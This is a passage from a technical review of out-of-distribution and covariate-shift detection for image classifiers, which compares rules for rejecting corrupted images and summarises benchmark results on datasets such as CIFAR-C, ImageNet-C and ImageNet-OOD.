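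This correction is sensible for an unknown class. For a van in light fog, $p(d_{\text{in}}\mid x)$ is also low, because the training distribution contained no such fog, but "van" may be the right answer and 0.9 a fair estimate of its probability. For known classes, Hsu and colleagues began with a narrower aim, to reject predictions with low confidence. They then argued that the single variable $d$ can serve for both kinds of shift, which makes every shifted image one to reject. Their tests of shift in known classes used pictures in different styles, such as sketches, rather than corrupted images.

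The rule is easiest to defend where a wrong answer does far more harm than a withheld one. Yang and colleagues consider detecting covariate shift controversial in general, but reasonable for some high-risk or privacy-sensitive uses. Their examples include medical image classification, where a model may have to be so conservative that it answers only for images like those it was trained on.

In other cases, the rule can discard many correct predictions. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the CIFAR-10 test images by increasing factors and measured a ResNet-34's accuracy on them.

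| Brightness factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (original images) | 93.7% |
| 2 | 80.4% |
| 3 | 55.2% |
| 4 | 37.9% |

Rejecting everything at factor 2 would discard about four right answers for each wrong one. Even at factor 4, more than a third of the rejected answers would be right.

The rule also needs a boundary between ordinary and shifted images, but it's unclear where on this scale to put it. Guérin and colleagues cite earlier work showing that new images almost never lie between the training images, because images have so many dimensions. Even an ordinary test image therefore requires some extrapolation, and only the training images are indisputably in-distribution.

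One definition they consider calls a set of images OOD if the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. With the level at 75%, factor 2 would count as in-distribution and factor 3 as OOD. This removes the ambiguity once someone has chosen the level, and it would suit the operator of the surveillance camera, who wants to know when accuracy has dropped. But the definition depends on the classifier, and because it applies to sets, it can't determine which individual images to reject.

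### Reject what the classifier gets wrong

Three groups arrived at the reject-mistakes rule with different vocabularies. Guérin and colleagues define the scope of a classifier $f$ as the set of inputs on which it is correct,

$$\mathcal{D}_f=\{x : f(x)=\Omega(x)\},$$

where $\Omega(x)$ is the correct class, and call the task of rejecting everything else out-of-model-scope detection. Averly and Chao, in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, call it model-specific OOD detection and give each image the label $+1$ if $f(x)=y$ and $-1$ otherwise. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, use the failure label. All three divide the images in the same way. Unknown classes need no separate clause, because the classifier is always wrong about them.

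Guérin and colleagues argue that people want OOD detection to catch errors, and that the shift label is only a stand-in for errors. Using it this way assumes that a network can correctly classify only the kinds of images in its training set. The stand-in is unnecessary when the test images' correct classes are known, because running the classifier then shows which answers are wrong.

Researchers tested how well out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors catch classification errors, using 27 sets of OOD images and two network designs. The sets included unknown classes, adversarial attacks, and brightened, blurred or pixelated images. For reference, they also measured how well a perfect detector of shift would catch errors. They concluded that very good results at detecting shift can give a false impression of safety, and that comparing detectors on those results doesn't identify the best one for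 catching errors.

Jaeger and colleagues similarly object that most papers on OOD detection say they aim to catch a classifier's failures, but test their scores against an "outlier" label that ignores the classifier. For covariate shifts, what counts as an outlier is highly subjective. With this label, a detector also gets credit for accepting ordinary images that the classifier gets wrong. They argue that if a score is supposed to catch a classifier's mistakes, the test should use those mistakes. They exempt anomaly detection, where there may be no classification task.

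Jaeger and colleagues also have an answer to the accept-all rule. They treat robustness and failure detection as successive tasks, in which better training prevents some failures and a score then has to detect the rest. A classifier ought to recognise the blurry dog, so it should be improved, but until it is, its user still needs to know when it fails.

Because the failure label depends on the classifier, a change that makes the classifier worse can make a detector look better. Suppose a classifier makes 10 mistakes, and on average each has a higher score than 80% of the correctly classified images, for an AUROC of 0.8. A new training method adds 10 mistakes that score above every correctly classified image. If the old mistakes rank as before, the AUROC rises to 0.9 even though the classifier is wrong twice as often. Jaeger and colleagues therefore recommend the area under the risk-coverage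 curve, which is the error rate among accepted images averaged over all thresholds. It reflects both the ranking and the number of mistakes.

Under this rule, a detector is also wrong to flag images for a thin film of dust that has not yet caused any errors. This is right if a flag means "do not trust this answer", but the shift label is more useful to someone who schedules lens cleaning and needs early warning.

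*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which looks at aircraft that land with the help of cameras, defines a model's scope as the inputs on which it is acceptably accurate. This is looser than Guérin and colleagues' formula, which requires only that the model classify the individual image correctly. The difference matters for images that a classifier gets right by luck.

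### Where the rules disagree

An image of a known class may be ordinary or shifted, and the classifier may be right or wrong about it, which gives four cases.

| Image | Classifier's answer | Accept-all | Reject-all | Reject-mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Right | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Ordinary | Wrong | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Shifted | Right | Accept | Reject | Accept |
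| Shifted | Wrong | Accept | Reject | Reject |

All three rules agree only on ordinary images that the classifier gets right. The reject-all rule depends only on whether an image is shifted, so despite its name, it accepts ordinary images even when the classifier gets them wrong.

The earlier camera example shows the consequences of the disagreement. The classifier got 100 of the 1,000 images taken through a clean lens wrong, and 300 of the 1,000 taken through a dirty one. The table assumes a detector that follows each rule perfectly.

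| Rule | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers let through |
|---|---|---|
| Accept-all | 0 | 400 |
| Reject-all | 700 | 100 |
| Reject-mistakes | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last row follow from the definition, and no real score achieves them.

Averly and Chao treat both of the simpler rules as special cases of their own, reject-mistakes, because two rules are equivalent when no image falls into a case where they differ. If the classifier is right about every ordinary image and wrong about every shifted one, the second and third rows of the table of cases are empty, and reject-mistakes becomes reject-all. If the classifier is right about every image, the second and fourth rows are empty, and reject-mistakes becomes accept-all.

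Some networks in the ImageNet-C results come close to satisfying one of the assumptions for particular corruptions, but none satisfies either exactly. AlexNet misclassified 92.3% of images with impulse noise, so the reject-mistakes rule would reject nearly all of them. ResNet-50 misclassified about 32% of images with the brightness corruption, so the same rule would accept about two in three. A fixed instruction to accept or reject all corrupted images can't suit both cases.

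### What happens to the shift when the classifier improves

Averly and Chao tested the two simpler rules on ImageNet-R, which contains ImageNet classes in other styles, such as paintings, cartoons and toys. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a ResNet-50 CLIP model that had no further training on ImageNet. For each model, they set a threshold on the maximum softmax probability (MSP) that accepted 95% of ordinary ImageNet images from the same classes, then counted how many ImageNet-R images it accepted. They later repeated the test with larger CLIP models.

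| Classifier | Accuracy on ImageNet-R | ImageNet-R images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 36.2% | 71.6% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 60.6% | 92.3% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 77.6% | 94.1% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 87.7% | 96.1% |

The threshold accepts about 95% of ordinary images, and it would accept about the same share of ImageNet-R images if MSP carried no information about the shift. With the CLIP models, it accepted close to 95% or slightly more. MSP would therefore score worse under the reject-all rule on the classifiers that handle the shift better. Accepting every image isn't safe either, since even the best of these models got one in eight wrong.

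Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Let $a$ be the accuracy on the shifted images, $u$ the share of correctly classified ones that pass the threshold, and $v$ the share of misclassified ones that pass. The share of shifted images accepted is

$$au+(1-a)v.$$

Right answers usually come with higher confidence, so $u$ is larger than $v$, and the accepted share rises with accuracy $a$. For example, if $u=0.95$ and $v=0.5$, raising accuracy from 36.2% to 60.6% would raise the accepted share from 66% to 77%.

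The actual rise was about twice as large, so improved accuracy may not be the whole cause. With the CLIP model that uses a ResNet-50, MSP accepted 92.3% of the images, but the model classified only 60.6% correctly. At least 31.7% of all the images were therefore accepted mistakes, which is at least 80% of the model's mistakes. With the ordinary ResNet-50, MSP accepted at most 72% of the mistakes, provided that it accepted right answers at least as often as wrong ones. The shift became harder to see partly because MSP rejected a smaller share of the mistakes. One likely reason is that this CLIP model is less accurate on ordinary photographs, so the threshold has to be low to accept 95% of them, including many doubtful ones. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of images collected in a similar way to ImageNet, the CLIP model scored 59.5%, compared with 72.4% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

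Higher accuracy does not always make the shift harder to detect, either. Among networks trained on ImageNet, accuracy on ImageNet-R rose from 33.1% for ResNet-18 to 44.0% for ViT-B/16, while the share of images accepted fell from 84.5% to 54.2%. These networks still misclassified most of the images, so a better confidence score could reject many mistakes. As accuracy approaches 100%, few mistakes remain to reject. If a classifier is as accurate and confident on shifted images as on ordinary ones, MSP cannot distinguish them.

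Averly and Chao set their threshold to accept 95% of the ordinary images that the classifier gets right. This threshold can be higher than one based on all ordinary images, because it excludes the misclassified ones, which tend to have low confidence. At this threshold, ResNet-50 with MSP accepted 86% of the ImageNet-R images it classified correctly and 34% of those it got wrong. They summarize performance with the F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, where the precision $P$ is the share of accepted shifted images that the classifier gets right, and the recall $R$ is the share of correctly classified shifted images that the detector accepts.

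Classifiers with higher accuracy on the shifted images generally had higher F1 scores. Averly and Chao take this to mean that better generalisation also makes it easier to separate right answers from wrong ones. But F1 rises with accuracy even if the detector accepts every image. Precision then equals the accuracy $a$ and recall is 1, so F1 is $2a/(1+a)$.

| Classifier | F1 with MSP | F1 if every image is accepted |
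|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 69.8% | 53.2% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 80.3% | 75.5% |

The CLIP model has a higher F1 than ResNet-50, but MSP adds only about 5 points to CLIP's F1, compared with 17 points for ResNet-50. For these two classifiers, CLIP's F1 is higher mostly because it made fewer mistakes.

### Invariance, and shifts that a classifier should refuse

Li and colleagues object to using a classifier's predictions to detect covariate shift at all, because engineers design networks to keep their predictions the same under such changes. A convolutional network, for instance, treats a shape in much the same way wherever it appears in an image, and data augmentation trains a network on altered copies of images with unchanged labels. A detector that relies on changes in the predictions can therefore work only where these methods fail.

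Suppose a network is invariant to a corruption $T$, so that it produces the same logits for $T(x)$ as for $x$. Any score computed from the logits is then also the same for both images, so its AUROC for telling corrupted images from clean ones is 0.5. The score still finds the classifier's mistakes exactly as well on corrupted images as on clean ones. Invariance therefore makes output-based scores useless under the reject-all rule without harming them under reject-mistakes. Feature-based scores may still detect the corruption, since the features can change when the logits don't.

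Li and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure, which teaches a network to spread its probability evenly over all classes when it receives images from a separate collection of outliers. Outlier exposure helped on most tests with unknown classes, but lowered accuracy on covariate-shifted images by over 10%. This is evidence that training for detection can damage generalisation, though only for one method and a small network. A separate program that checks images for dirt without changing the classifier would avoid the problem.

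They also prefer generalisation only for mild shifts. Anthony and colleagues argue that some covariate shifts should lead to refusal, especially in medicine. Ink or a similar artefact can hide, distort or remove the visual cues for a diagnosis. The possible diagnoses stay the same, but the image no longer contains enough information to choose between them, and the classifier may still be highly confident. In their skin-lesion tests, purple ink lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points.

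That drop alone doesn't justify refusing every image with ink, since the classifier may still classify many of them correctly. Their claim that a detector should also flag some correct answers is the more serious challenge to the reject-mistakes rule. If ink covers a benign lesion and the classifier happens to label it benign, the answer is correct but nobody should rely on it. Anthony and colleagues accept that shifts range from harmless corruptions to ones that make the task impossible, with no agreed boundary. Yang and colleagues mention a definition of OOD detection that allows such refusals, because it covers both images to which a model can't generalise and those to which it isn't supposed to.

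### A blur that removes the label

Guérin and colleagues show a photograph of a dog after extreme brightening and ask whether it is still a dog. A very strong blur raises the same problem. Imagine one that turns many pictures of vans and buses into the same grey smear $z$. Each blurred picture keeps the label of its clean original, so the corruption preserves labels by construction. The probability of a class given the smear, however, now depends on which scenes the blur has merged:

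$$p'(y\mid z)=\frac{\sum_{x:\,T(x)=z}p(x,y)}{\sum_{x:\,T(x)=z}p(x)}.$$

If 70 of every 100 scenes that end up as this smear contain a van and 30 contain a bus, then $p'(\text{van}\mid z)=0.7$, and no classifier can be right about more than 70 of them. As with the view through thick mud, there may be no training value to compare this with. If something like the smear did occur in training, perhaps as a close-up of grey cloth, it had a different label. Either way, $p(y\mid x)$ has not stayed the same in any useful sense, even though nobody changed a label.

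The accept-all rule does badly here. It accepts the smears because "van" and "bus" are both on the classifier's list, although the picture doesn't show which is right. The reject-all rule sensibly rejects them. The reject-mistakes rule is impossible to follow because it requires different decisions on identical pixels. If the classifier labels every smear "van", a detector should accept the 70 that were once vans and reject the 30 that were once buses. For a medical classifier with two equally common classes, the rule would count about half the answers as acceptable even when the image retained no information about the class.

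A small change to the rule fixes this. Instead of asking whether the answer $\hat{y}$ happened to be right, one can ask how likely it was to be right given the picture:

$$r(z)=p'(\hat{y}\mid z).$$

A detector then rejects every image for which $r(z)$ is below some level, such as 0.9, so it rejects all 100 smears, including those classified correctly by luck. The right level depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with a withheld one. This rule is close to the looser definition of model scope in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, which requires acceptable accuracy.

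Failure labels are useful for testing a detector even though nobody can measure $r(z)$ from a single photograph. Over many images, chance successes and failures average out, and the score that ranks images by their true chance of failure has the highest expected AUROC on the failure label. On the 100 smears alone, even this score would have an expected AUROC of 0.5. A low AUROC on very severe corruptions may therefore mean that the images no longer contain the information a detector needs.

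*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding a prediction, even a confident one, whenever the network's internal representation lacks the features on which its predictions normally rely. A prediction on a smeared image without those features would be discarded even if it was correct by luck. The method requires knowing reliably which features the network uses.

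Human judgement is not a safe substitute for such tests. Guérin and colleagues point out that the images people find difficult aren't necessarily the ones a network tends to misclassify. If a network can still tell vans from buses under a blur that prevents any person from doing so, $r(z)$ is high and the detector should accept the image.

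## How corrupted images are used to test detectors of shift and of unknown classes

Researchers use corrupted images in two kinds of test. In a shift-detection test, which applies the reject-all rule, a detector should flag corrupted images and accept ordinary ones. An unknown-class test, which applies the accept-all rule, mixes corrupted images of known classes with images of unknown classes, and a detector should flag only the unknown classes. A score that rises steeply as an image degrades will therefore do well in the shift-detection test and badly in the unknown-class test.

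### Flagging corrupted images at each severity

In *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) tested shift detection at every severity level of CIFAR-100-C, the corrupted version of CIFAR-100. They used 13 types of corruption and two networks: VGG16, an older convolutional design with 77.0% accuracy on the uncorrupted images, and ViT-B/16, a transformer with 86.6%.

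Their own score, MACS, uses many of the network's layers. At each layer, it compresses the data into a short list of numbers, finds the clusters of training images that the list most resembles, and estimates the new image's class from the classes of those training images. MACS then compares the estimates from all layers with the usual pattern for the predicted class, which comes from training images that the network classified correctly and confidently. It treats an image as suspicious if its pattern differs from the usual one.

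Corrupted images became easier to distinguish from ordinary ones as the corruption became more severe. On ViT-B/16, MACS had a higher AUROC than every other score that needed no corrupted examples. On VGG16, MACS matched a multi-layer version of the Mahalanobis score that Capelli and colleagues had trained on corrupted images.

For each score, they also set a threshold that accepted 95% of the ordinary images the network classified correctly. The table gives the share of all images that passed each score's threshold on ViT-B/16. The figures for ordinary images follow from the network's accuracy and the share of misclassified images that passed.

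| Score | Ordinary | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACS | 90% | 81% | 75% | 71% | 66% | 57% |
| MSP | 90% | 84% | 79% | 75% | 71% | 65% |
| Feature squeezing | 92% | 88% | 85% | 82% | 80% | 73% |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 93% | 90% | 88% | 86% | 83% | 78% |
| Rel-U | 93% | 92% | 92% | 92% | 92% | 93% |

Feature squeezing compares the network's output before and after simple image filters. Rel-U learns from labelled ordinary images which patterns of class probabilities tend to accompany mistakes, and it hardly reacted to corruption. When Capelli and colleagues trained the multi-layer Mahalanobis detector to separate right answers from wrong ones on ordinary images, it was similarly insensitive, accepting 94% of images at corruption level 1 and 89% at level 5.

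Capelli and colleagues conclude that MSP is over-confident on ordinary and corrupted images alike, whatever the severity, which makes it unreliable for detecting corruption. Their figures support part of this, since MSP still accepted 65% of images at level 5. But the share fell steadily as severity rose, so MSP did respond. If the detector reported only "flagged" or "not flagged" at this threshold, its AUROC would rise from 0.53 at level 1 to 0.62 at level 5. The corresponding rise for MACS would be from 0.54 to 0.66. (An AUROC over all thresholds can differ from these values.)

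Whether MSP is over-confident also depends on how often the network classifies the accepted images correctly. With the same threshold and network, MSP accepted only 34% of house-number photographs and 49% of scene photographs, so it flagged even the most strongly corrupted images less often than it flagged these unknown classes.

### Detectors built on generative models

Scores that use a classifier may miss changes that the classifier ignores. A generative model avoids this limitation because it learns what the training images look like without a classification task.

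Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, use a normalising flow, a network that turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $z$ through reversible steps. Training makes these numbers follow a simple distribution $p_Z$, usually a Gaussian. Because the steps are reversible, the model can calculate an exact probability density for any image:

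$$\log p(x)=\log p_Z(z)+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The first term measures how probable the numbers $z$ are. The second corrects for how much the transformation stretches or compresses the space around the image.

Flows often assign higher density to foreign images than to familiar ones, so flagging images with low density can miss the foreign ones. Viviers and colleagues review two explanations. Flows tend to model relations between neighbouring pixels more than an image's content, and familiar images need not have the highest density. A list of 3,072 independent standard Gaussian numbers, as many as a CIFAR image has pixel values, illustrates the second explanation. The density is highest when every number is zero, but such a list would be extremely unusual, because a random list, treated as a vector, almost always has a length near 55.

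Their method, CovariateFlow, blurs the image slightly to obtain its coarse content $x_L$. Subtracting this from the original leaves the fine detail $x_H=x-x_L$. The flow learns $p(x_H\mid x_L)$, or which details normally accompany a given coarse picture. The final score combines this density with a typicality measure based on how sharply the log density changes with the pixels. Viviers and colleagues report accurate detection on CIFAR-10-C and on a corrupted 200-class version of ImageNet, using a model with fewer than a million parameters.

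They define covariate shift as a change in fine detail given the coarse picture, while the distribution of coarse pictures stays the same. This definition fits noise and pixelation. Fog and changes in brightness or contrast keep the classes the same but also alter the coarse picture, so the definition fits them poorly. The detector may still flag these corruptions if the remaining detail no longer matches the coarse picture.

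Viviers and colleagues see the detector's independence from the classifier as an advantage, because it doesn't need a well-trained classifier and its decisions don't change when the classifier is replaced. However, this independence also means that the detector's output can't reflect how well the classifier performs under the shift.

Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, want a detector to identify the kind of shift as well as its presence, because an operator might discard a corrupted image but collect images of a new class for retraining. Their method, DISC, uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images step by step. DISC records several statistics at different noise levels, producing a list of numbers instead of a single score. In experiments with a model trained on butterfly images, a measure of structural similarity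 separated flipped or partly blacked-out images from ordinary ones, while a measure of perceptual similarity was more sensitive to photographs from CIFAR.

They first tested existing scores, including energy and Mahalanobis distance, on networks trained on CIFAR-10. The scores separated each of several foreign sets well from CIFAR-10, but the foreign sets' scores overlapped heavily with one another, so it was much harder to identify which set an image came from.

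Jaziri and colleagues also prove that any single score has this limitation in principle. Suppose a corrupted cat and a butterfly both score 0.7. A stream with more of the cats and a stream with more of the butterflies could then have identical score distributions, and no test that uses only the score could tell the streams apart. The proof doesn't show that real corrupted images and real unknown classes produce identical distributions. The same argument also applies to a list of numbers if different images can produce the same list. The case for DISC therefore rests on its experiments, in which Jaziri and colleagues report that it matched or surpassed leading detectors and could also classify the type of shift.

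### The full-spectrum test

An unknown-class test requires a detector to make the distinction that these overlapping scores obscure. The full-spectrum version measures how well a score separates images of unknown classes from a pool of ordinary and covariate-shifted images.

The AUROC is an average over pairs of images, so the result depends on the composition of the pool. If a fraction $w$ of the known-class images are ordinary, then

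$$A_{\text{full}}=w\,A_{\text{ordinary}}+(1-w)\,A_{\text{shifted}},$$

where $A_{\text{ordinary}}$ and $A_{\text{shifted}}$ are the AUROCs for separating each part of the pool from the unknown classes. A score with an AUROC of 80% on ordinary images and 55% on shifted ones gets 67.5% if the two parts are equal in size. With three shifted images for every ordinary one, the same score gets 61.3%. Full-spectrum results are therefore comparable only if the tests use the same mixture.

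In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2026) compared more than 20 scores on such a test. Their method, RAS, edits an image's features before computing its energy. It sorts the feature values and replaces the largest with the average largest value among familiar images, the second largest with the average second largest, and so on. This keeps the features in the same order of strength but removes any unusual pattern in their strengths. The older methods ReAct and ASH-S also edit the features. ReAct caps very high values, while ASH-S sets most of the smaller values to zero and enlarges the rest.

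The table gives AUROCs averaged over five sets of unknown classes. The classifiers are a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and a ResNet-18 for ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

| Score | ImageNet, ordinary test | ImageNet, full-spectrum | ImageNet-200, ordinary test | ImageNet-200, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 84.0% | 66.7% | 87.5% | 59.0% |
| ReAct | 87.2% | 73.6% | 88.1% | 60.9% |
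| RAS | 86.6% | 70.3% | 89.5% | 63.6% |
| ASH-S | 89.7% | 76.3% | 90.5% | 67.2% |

Adding shifted images lowered every AUROC in the table by at least 13 points. Plain MSP had full-spectrum AUROCs of 67.7% on ImageNet and 61.4% on ImageNet-200. It did better than energy on both datasets and slightly better than ReAct on ImageNet-200.

The averages combine very different results for different sets of unknown classes. On ImageNet, the nearest-neighbour score had a full-spectrum AUROC of 90.3% when the unknown images were close-ups of textures. On SSB-Hard, whose unknown classes are much closer in meaning to the known ones, its AUROC was 43.8%, worse than guessing. ASH-S got 54.7% on SSB-Hard and MSP got 56.7%. The full-spectrum averages also don't separate the effect of corruptions from that of other covariate shifts.

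### Unknown classes without a change of style

Texture close-ups differ from ImageNet photographs in general appearance as well as in class, so a score can flag them on appearance alone. In *ImageNet-OOD*, William Yang, Byron Zhang and Olga Russakovsky tried to remove the difference in appearance by building a dataset of the same name, whose images closely resemble ordinary ImageNet photographs but show other classes.

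The researchers started with ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the 1,000 standard classes come, because all its images went through the same collection process. ImageNet-21K arranges its classes in a hierarchy of meanings, and the researchers removed the 1,000 known classes along with every category broader or narrower than these. "Frozen dessert", for example, contains pictures of ice cream, which is a known class. They also removed all living things, because the hierarchy misses some overlaps between them. For example, "herbivore" includes pictures of cattle, but the hierarchy doesn't connect the two.

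A network may also learn broader categories than its labels suggest. A classifier trained to separate dogs from vehicles may have learned to separate animals from vehicles, so it's unclear whether a cat is an unknown class or an unusual example of a known one. The researchers used the hierarchy to find the broadest categories that would still separate the known classes, and excluded candidates that fell within them.

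They made the final selection by hand because some candidate classes were too close to known ones. A viola is almost impossible to distinguish from a violin in a photograph, and nearly every picture of an aqualung shows a scuba diver. Violin and scuba diver are both known classes. After 20 hours of choosing classes and six hours of checking images, they had 31,807 images in 637 classes. The dataset contains no unknown animals or plants, so it can't test difficult cases such as the viceroy butterfly, which resembles a monarch.

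Controlling for style changed the ranking of the scores. On OpenImage-O, a set of unknown classes from a different source, ViM had an AUROC of 88.9% and MSP had 84.6%. On ImageNet-OOD, both had 79.8%, and none of the nine scores in the study beat MSP by a full percentage point. Part of ViM's lead on OpenImage-O may come from its tendency to flag texture-like images, which seem to be more common there.

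These AUROCs are averages over 13 convolutional networks, but small differences between them could still depend on how the networks were trained. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training. On average, detection of unknown classes improved with accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, then declined slightly among more accurate versions. No detector was best for every version.

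### Corrupted images against unknown classes

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky then replaced the ordinary ImageNet images with ImageNet-C. A good detector of unknown classes should still give higher scores to ImageNet-OOD, since ImageNet-C contains only known classes.

For each score, they also set a threshold that rejected 75% of the ImageNet-OOD images and measured the share of correctly classified images that the same threshold rejected.

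| Score | AUROC, ordinary vs unknown | AUROC, corrupted vs unknown | Right answers discarded, ordinary | Right answers discarded, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.8% | 55.5% | 18.0% | 53.6% |
| Maximum logit | 80.5% | 52.3% | 17.8% | 65.6% |
| Energy | 79.9% | 51.5% | 19.3% | 67.4% |
| ViM | 79.8% | 46.4% | 22.2% | 85.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 64.8% | 43.6% | 59.0% | 91.7% |
| Nearest neighbour | 59.3% | 39.7% | 57.8% | 92.3% |

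MSP, the best score on corrupted images, was only slightly better than guessing. ViM, Mahalanobis and nearest neighbour fell below 50%, so on average they rated a corrupted picture of a known object as more out-of-distribution than a clean picture of an unknown one.

A low AUROC here does not by itself show that a score has failed. The networks misclassify many of the ImageNet-C images, and MSP's low confidence in those images does not raise its AUROC. It does count in MSP's favor under the failure label, where MSP's lead over the other scores was larger.

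The counts of discarded right answers avoid this problem because they include only images the classifier labelled correctly. A detector that rejected 75% of images at random would discard 75% of the right answers. MSP discarded 53.6% of them on corrupted images, so it retained some ability to recognise known classes. ViM discarded 85.3%, which is worse than random rejection. It had been almost as good as MSP on clean images, so an operator who chose between them from those results would have little warning of this difference.

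### What the scores react to

A simple explanation would be that corrupted images are further from the training images than images of unknown classes are. The researchers tested a version of this explanation with ImageNet-R's renditions of known classes. They divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each by each image's distance to the closest ImageNet image. They measured the distances with a separate network trained without labels on a different collection of photographs.

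More distant groups were generally easier to detect, but at similar distances, energy, ViM and ReAct detected the renditions more easily than the unknown classes. With a straight line fitted to each dataset, this difference was statistically significant for these three scores but not for MSP. Distance alone, at least as this network measures it, therefore doesn't explain why the three scores are so sensitive to covariate shift.

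In one example, a ResNet-50 correctly classified an ImageNet photograph of an ostrich with nearly 100% confidence. MSP, energy, ViM and ReAct all scored the photograph as more familiar than 99% of the images in ImageNet-OOD. After the researchers zoomed the image, the network still classified it correctly with 98% confidence, but some of the scores changed considerably.

| Score | Unknown-class images rated less familiar than the zoomed ostrich |
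|---|---|
| MSP | 95.3% |
| Energy | 83.7% |
| ViM | 61.6% |
| ReAct | 61.4% |

At a threshold that rejected 75% of the unknown-class images, ViM and ReAct would reject the ostrich image, while MSP and energy would accept it. This example shows that a score can change sharply while the classifier's answer and confidence barely change, but not how often this happens.

One test used five untrained ResNet-50s with random weights. The researchers computed seven common scores for ordinary ImageNet images, ImageNet-OOD, ImageNet-R, and ImageNet-C images with blur or noise at severity 5. They argued that because the networks had not learned from any images, no image should score as more familiar than any other, and every AUROC should be close to 0.5.

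ImageNet-OOD behaved as expected. Blurred images, however, had AUROCs above 0.5, so they tended to score as out-of-distribution. Noisy images had AUROCs below 0.5, so they tended to score as more in-distribution than ordinary photographs. ImageNet-R also tended to score as in-distribution. The same bias appeared in two other convolutional designs, except for ViM on one of them.

Learned knowledge of ostriches or vans cannot explain these results, so they must come from the images' low-level statistics and the way the network processes them. One plausible mechanism is that random filters respond to differences between neighbouring pixels. Blur removes these differences, which would weaken the features and flatten the logits, while noise adds differences and would have the opposite effect. MSP and energy would then score blurred images as unfamiliar and noisy images as familiar, whatever the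 images show.

The argument that every AUROC should be 0.5 is strongest for scores that use only the logits. ViM also compares an image's features with those of the training images, so even with random weights it can reasonably flag a blurred image as different from them. The test also doesn't show how much of the bias remains after training. Trained networks probably don't score heavy noise as familiar, since it greatly increases their error. Still, a high AUROC for detecting blur is weak evidence that a score reflects what the classifier has learned, because an untrained network can produce the same effect.

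### When known and unknown objects are both corrupted

Comparing corrupted known classes with clean unknown ones is a severe test, but it doesn't match the case of the surveillance camera, where dirt on the lens would obscure unfamiliar objects too. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* therefore applies the same corruption, at severity 5, to both known and unknown classes.

The paper introduces DART, which adapts to a stream of incoming images without labels and without changing the classifier. DART uses MSP to divide the first batch into probable known and unknown classes, then averages the features of each group to obtain two reference points, $p_K$ and $p_U$. For each later image with features $z$, it computes

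$$s(x)=\frac{\lVert z-p_K\rVert}{\lVert z-p_K\rVert+\lVert z-p_U\rVert}.$$

The score is near 0 for an image close to the known-class point and near 1 for one close to the unknown-class point. DART uses these scores to split the new batch, discards outliers and moves both points gradually towards the new averages. It repeats this at several layers of the network and averages the results, because different corruptions disrupt different layers. Every tenth batch, it uses MSP to check whether the two points have swapped roles.

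The table gives average AUROCs for a large convolutional network, RegNetY-16GF, with ImageNet as the known classes. The averages cover five sets of unknown classes and, for the corrupted images, all 15 corruptions.

| Score | Clean images | Both groups at severity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.9% | 72.8% |
| Energy | 85.5% | 76.2% |
| ViM | 87.6% | 30.3% |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 80.6% | 26.3% |
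| Nearest neighbour | 75.9% | 37.8% |
| DART | 96.1% | 89.1% |

ViM went from slightly better than MSP to far worse than guessing. The paper attributes such failures to reliance on statistics from the clean training images, which no longer describe known classes after corruption. These failures did not occur on CIFAR-100-C, where AUROC was 62.9% for ViM, 65.4% for nearest neighbour and 61.6% for MSP. The network in that test had been trained on AugMix's distorted images, which may have made the corruptions less disruptive.

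DART's advantage also varied. On ImageNet, its AUROC under corruption ranged from 66.6% to 99.4%, depending on the unknown classes. On CIFAR-100-C, it averaged 77.7%, lower than OODD's 83.6%. OODD also adapts to incoming images, but it also uses training data.

The main tests favoured DART by making half of every batch unknown, whereas a real camera might capture an unknown object only occasionally. In a separate experiment on clean images with a ResNet-50, DART's AUROC fell from 96.5% to 70.3% when the unknown share dropped from 50% to 10%. Starting with five balanced batches and updating the reference points more slowly restored it to 96.2%, and kept it at 89.2% when 1% of images were unknown. But an operator without labels would struggle to assemble balanced batches.

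DART also depends on the two groups being about equally corrupted. With known classes at severity 5 and unknown ones at severity 1, its AUROC was 0.3%, so it ranked almost every pair of known and unknown images in the wrong order. The paper suggests that the heavily corrupted known classes had lower MSP than the mildly corrupted unknown ones, so the check for swapped roles didn't correct the mistake. According to the paper, such a mismatch is unlikely when all images come from the same environment. Dirt on a lens might affect every object similarly, but fog obscures distant objects more than near ones. If the known objects were mostly far away and the unknown ones close to the camera, the mismatch could occur within a single scene.

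## Predicting the error rate on a set of corrupted images from its average out-of-distribution score

Techapanurak and Okatani predicted a classifier's error rate on sets of corrupted images from each set's average out-of-distribution (OOD) score, then compared the predictions with the actual error rates. On ImageNet, predictions from the best OOD scores were off by about 4 percentage points on average, and those from the worst by about 15.

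### The method's origin in language processing

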